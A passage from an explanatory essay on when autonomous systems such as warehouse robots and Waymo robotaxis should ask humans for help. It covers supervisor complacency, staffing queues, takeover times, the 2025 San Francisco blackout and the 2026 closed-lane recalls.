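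In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and performance. In their experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that caused visible failures, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. They were still checking the code, but with generic checks that couldn't reveal the particular fault.

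In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A supervisor who has approved hundreds of correct choices in a row has the same reason to stop checking them.

A plant could check for this by adding a few items with known answers to the supervisor's requests, including some that the robot appears to have got wrong. The share that the supervisor gets wrong would be an estimate of h, the human error rate in the rule for deferring. Each test item also takes up some of the supervisor's attention.

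### How many supervisors?

To illustrate, suppose a company runs a thousand robots, each robot requests help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes of a person's time, including switching tasks. That is 2,000 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep 33 people busy without a break.

The company needs more than 33 people, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and vary in length as standard queueing models assume, robots would wait about two and a half minutes on average with 34 people, but only a few seconds with 40. Some supervisors therefore have to be idle at any moment for robots to get help quickly.

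Robots that share a model can also become uncertain at the same time. Suppose a supplier introduces new packaging, and every robot starts asking for help once every ten minutes. The requests would amount to 12,000 minutes of work per hour, enough for 200 people. A staff of 40 can answer only 20 requests a minute, so each of the thousand robots would get help about once every 50 minutes and spend about 40 of those minutes waiting.

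Hiring 160 extra people for such an event would be wasteful if it happens only twice a year. If all the requests concern the same packaging, one supervisor's answer could settle most of them, but the system would have to detect that they are the same question. Otherwise, the robots need something safe to do while they wait, such as setting the item aside.

Queues can form even with a few robots. In the user study, each participant supervised three robots, which were idle for an average of 26 time steps with ThriftyDAgger and 38 with SafeDAgger.

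### Are people better at close cases?

Cases close to the decision boundary may be hard for people too, especially when the supervisor sees only what the robot sees. Comparing overall accuracy doesn't show whether people do better than the agent on the cases the trigger selects.

The evidence that they do is weak. In the test that sent a model's low-confidence items to people, the people did worse on those items than the model. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* studied the reverse arrangement, with AI helping radiologists. Without help, the radiologists' assessments ranked a random cancer case above a random healthy one 83.0% of the time. AI help in general raised this to 84.0%, and help on uncertain cases raised it to 84.3%. The ranges of uncertainty around these figures overlap almost completely, so they don't show that concentrating on uncertain cases made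 much difference.

The trigger can also change how well people perform, because it determines the mix of cases they see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that common methods of deferring send a disproportionate share of the rarer categories to humans. In one test on chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. A trigger based on the model's confidence passed on about 10% of all X-rays, but 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

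They then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies, drawn from those a model had deferred, into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People who saw equal numbers of each type got 75% right on average. Those who saw nine of one type for every one of the other got 65% or 66% right.

The lower accuracy came from errors on the common type, not the rare one. People classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that after a long run of identical answers, people began to doubt themselves and switched to the wrong one. Participants received no warning that the mix might be uneven and no feedback on their answers.

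Earlier research on visual search found the opposite problem, that people miss a larger share of the targets when no more than about 10% of images contain one. This happens to airport screeners and to doctors reading mammograms. In the false-alarm example, 7.5% of the requests were real errors, so a supervisor might miss many of them for this reason alone. Either way, human accuracy estimated from an ordinary mix of cases may not hold for the mix that a trigger produces.

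### Choosing from a short list

An agent can also handle close cases by ruling out the poor options and letting a human choose among the rest. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. The map was a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out, and the fire could then spread from the others.

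An AI agent scored every burning square, and the system rescaled the scores so that the best was 1 and the worst 0. Players could choose only squares whose scores were within a set distance of the best, apart from a small random adjustment. For example, if the distance is 0.1 and the top three scores are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.60, the player can choose between the first two squares. If the second score were 0.70, the player would have to take the agent's choice.

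With the best distance, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than people who could choose any burning square. They also did 2.3% better than the agent alone, even though the agent was much better than unaided people. The system gave people a real choice only when the agent's top scores were close, and in those cases their judgement added something to the agent's.

The gain over the agent was small but statistically significant. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from one toy game, and they found the best distance by trying many values with human players. A company would have to repeat that search for its own task.

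The method also saved no attention, because people had to choose a square at every step, even when the list contained only one. The agent could make those single-option moves itself without changing the outcome, which would turn the system into a margin trigger. But the player would then face each remaining choice without having watched the fire develop, and the experiment didn't test whether people would choose as well under those conditions.

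## What has happened when vehicles ask for help?

A car at speed keeps moving while a person works out what to do, so a trigger has to fire early and for a good reason. Most of the detailed measurements come from experiments. Robotaxi companies and regulators have published mostly about cases where something went wrong.

### A second opinion on Autopilot

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, ran a neural network alongside the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within a lane while the driver watches. Autopilot gave drivers very little information about its uncertainty, so the researchers needed a trigger that used only its steering. They trained their network on video from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 cars. The network used changes in the view over the previous second to compute a steering angle.

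The trigger worked in three steps:

1. It limited both steering angles to 10 degrees either way and divided them by 10, so that each lay between −1 and 1.
2. It took the difference between the two for each video frame and added up the differences over one second, which is 30 frames.
3. It alerted the driver if the total passed a threshold.

The best threshold was 10, which means that the two systems differed by an average of 3.3 degrees for a full second.

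Fridman and colleagues tested this on 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver took over or Autopilot handed back control. They compared one-second windows from around each disengagement (five seconds before to one second after) with windows from ordinary driving. The trigger classified 90.4% of the windows correctly. This figure is the accuracy on an even mix of the two kinds of window, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of difficult disengagements that the system predicted.

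Windows near a disengagement are less common in real driving than in an even mix. If all 6,500 disengagements fell within the 420 hours, there was one about every four minutes, and the six-second periods around them made up 2.6% of the driving. If the trigger was also wrong equally often on both kinds of window, only about a fifth of its alerts would have been near a disengagement, and the driver would have seen more than five minutes of false alerts per hour.

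Drivers don't always disengage because the car made a mistake. Taking the wheel to leave the motorway counts the same as taking it to prevent a crash. The network had also learned from Autopilot's own steering, so it had probably picked up some of Autopilot's consistent errors, and its steering would match Autopilot's in those cases.

The same paper measures shared errors directly with two image classifiers, which disagreed on 23.3% of about 50,000 photographs. If a perfect human settled every disagreement, the main classifier's error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% if the human checked the same number of photographs at random. Both classifiers gave the same wrong answer on the remaining 10.7%, so those photographs would not be sent to the human.

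The researchers also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where it compared the two steering angles and displayed warnings in under 0.2 seconds. They report that it seemed to work reliably in a rush-hour demonstration. They didn't test whether the warnings made anyone drive better.

### Asking an expert in a simulator

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) presents robust imitative planning, in which several networks learn from an expert's driving and each rates how likely the expert would be to take a proposed path. The planner uses disagreement among the networks first to choose a path and then to ask for help. In the most cautious version, it judges each path by its lowest rating, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does.

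Suppose, for illustration, that three networks rate "stay in lane" at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and "slow down and move left" at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Staying in lane has the better average, but one network rates it very low, so the planner responds to the disagreement by moving left, without asking a human for help.

An adaptive version, AdaRIP, uses the same disagreement to decide when to query the expert, then updates its networks with the answer while driving. Robust imitative planning detected unfamiliar conditions and recovered from them in tests on nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, and in the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers released a set of unfamiliar driving scenes for others to use in similar tests.

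These tests are good evidence that disagreement between models can help a car in new surroundings. They provide little evidence about handing control to a person, because an expert in a simulator can respond immediately, while a real driver may first have to look up from a phone.

### The driver who has looked away

A driver using Autopilot is supposed to watch the road the whole time. Under conditional automation, the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car signals.

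Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people took to resume control from an automated car in a simulator at 70 mph. Nothing dangerous was happening, so they could take their time. The fastest responses took about 2 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers roughly 60 metres, and the slowest took about 26 seconds, or roughly 800 metres.

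Drivers may also take the wheel before they are ready to drive. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control. Average reaction time would therefore be a poor basis for a trigger, since many drivers are slower than average and even those who react quickly may not yet understand the situation.

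UN Regulation No. 157, which sets rules for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, requires the car to bring itself to a stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. Normally, the car may not begin to stop until at least 10 seconds after the request. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve itself.

The regulation also sets different timing for events known in advance and those detected on the way. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop beforehand if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, the car must issue the request when it detects the event.

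A closeness trigger has no such timetable. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is heading for a closed lane and must choose between staying and merging. Its margin, again using illustrative numbers, is 0.90 at 300 metres from the cones, 0.60 at 150 metres and 0.15 at 60 metres. A trigger set at 0.20 might not fire until the car is 60 metres away, which gives the driver two seconds before it reaches the cones.

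To give ten seconds' notice, the trigger would have to fire at 300 metres, where the margin is 0.90. If the margin is also about 0.90 on an empty road, a trigger set to fire at that level would fire constantly. The current margin isn't enough, so the car needs to predict that its margin will fall, for example from a map of roadworks or a model trained on what happened next in similar situations.

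### A question for someone far away

A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, uses remote assistance, in which the car stays in control and a worker elsewhere answers a question about what it should do.

Waymo described the arrangement in a 2024 post called *Fleet Response*. The worker sees through the car's cameras and can tell it that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The car takes the answer into account but does the driving itself. This is much closer to the supervisor's two buttons for the pizza box than to taking the joystick, and nobody has to steer over a delayed video link.

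Asking for help works best if the car has somewhere safe to wait. A car can wait a minute for an answer with little disruption if it has pulled over, but not if it has stopped in a junction, where it blocks other traffic.

Waymo's fleet is now large enough that rare situations come up often. Its latest recalls cover 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes its cars as repeatedly meeting situations they have no script for.

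How often the cars ask for help is much less clear. Waymo has said that its cars request help when they are unsure, but not how they measure their uncertainty, so there is no basis for assuming that they use a margin, an ensemble or a conformal threshold.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights at major junctions. At one point it affected 130,000 electricity customers. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

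The cars already had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. But they sometimes also sent a confirmation check, Waymo's term for a request that a remote worker approve the plan.

In a statement quoted by Hoodline (2025), Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that the outage had caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves.

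In its account, Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how many people answered them or how long the delays were. The account also doesn't establish how much of the traffic jam the cars caused. In the same statement, quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That is plausible, though Waymo had an obvious interest in saying so.

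The case is useful because each request could have been sensible on its own. A dark traffic light is unusual, a mistake at a junction can be serious, and a check probably takes little time on a normal day. The problem was that many cars requested checks for the same reason at once, as with the new packaging in the staffing example.

Chow's rule helps explain why a fixed threshold fails here, because c, the penalty for a request, rises with the queue. It might include a ten-second wait at a junction when a worker is free, and a ten-minute wait when there is a queue (both figures are illustrative). Cars should then ask for help less often, even though each crossing is just as uncertain. A trigger based only on the situation in front of the car can't make this adjustment, because it doesn't take the length of the queue into account.

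A car could proceed under the four-way-stop rule if nobody answers its request within, say, 30 seconds. That would have kept some cars moving in San Francisco, but it would also have removed the human check when many cars were unsure. Removing the check is acceptable only if the default is safe. Proceeding seems fairly safe at a dark traffic light, but it would be dangerous for a car that is unsure whether a road is flooded.

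Waymo's update instead gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross the affected junctions more decisively, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo also said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the deployment's current size.

This seems like the right kind of fix for a doubt that many cars share, because one fact answers all of their questions at once. It only covers power cuts, though, and the next surge of requests may have a different cause.​

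### Closed lanes and hand signals

In San Francisco the cars asked too much. The recalls of 2026 raise the opposite possibility, that cars made mistakes without asking at all.

The first of these recalls followed incidents in the spring. Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones in the Phoenix area, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". A passenger can't tell from a car's movements whether it has requested help, though the movements may suggest indecision.

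The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, explains the causes of the defect in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

The problem came back, and Waymo counted eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but that three cars entered lanes closed off with cones a few days later. Another car tried to pass a police rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that most human drivers would stay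 behind the police car even if they had never seen the manoeuvre before.

California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. The company filed two recalls on November 19. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy.

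The second recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The cars stopped for the signal but didn't always stay stopped. In one case, a car obeyed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on November 6.

The published descriptions of the recalls cover what the cars did on the road, but not whether a car sent a request for help, when it sent one, or what a worker answered. We therefore can't tell from them whether these cars failed to ask or asked and still failed.

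The official wording gives some hints. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone may be as confident as the sorting robot was about the e-cigarette, in which case lowering the threshold for asking for help would do little good. A car that detects the cones but gives more weight to avoiding another hazard has the wrong priorities. It might be close to a decision boundary or far from one, depending on how wrong those priorities are.

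The hand-signal collision may have more to do with when a car resumes driving than with when it asks for help. The car had apparently interpreted the officer's signal correctly at first. If it then treated losing sight of the officer as a new situation, its confidence could have risen again without good reason. A stricter condition for resuming, such as a clear signal to go or an answer from a remote worker, might have kept the car stopped.

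Waymo had seen a similar pattern with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

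Investigators would need the request log for each incident to find out whether better triggers would have helped. If the car made no request, they would check whether its uncertainty had risen. If it did make one, they would check whether the request came early enough, whether the remote worker could see the cones or the officer, whether the worker's answer was right, and whether the car followed it. Each failure needs a different fix, and hiring more remote staff would solve only some of them.

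Waymo's interim measure for closed freeway lanes is to keep its cars off freeways entirely, regardless of how uncertain the cars are. This includes the many stretches where they would have driven well.
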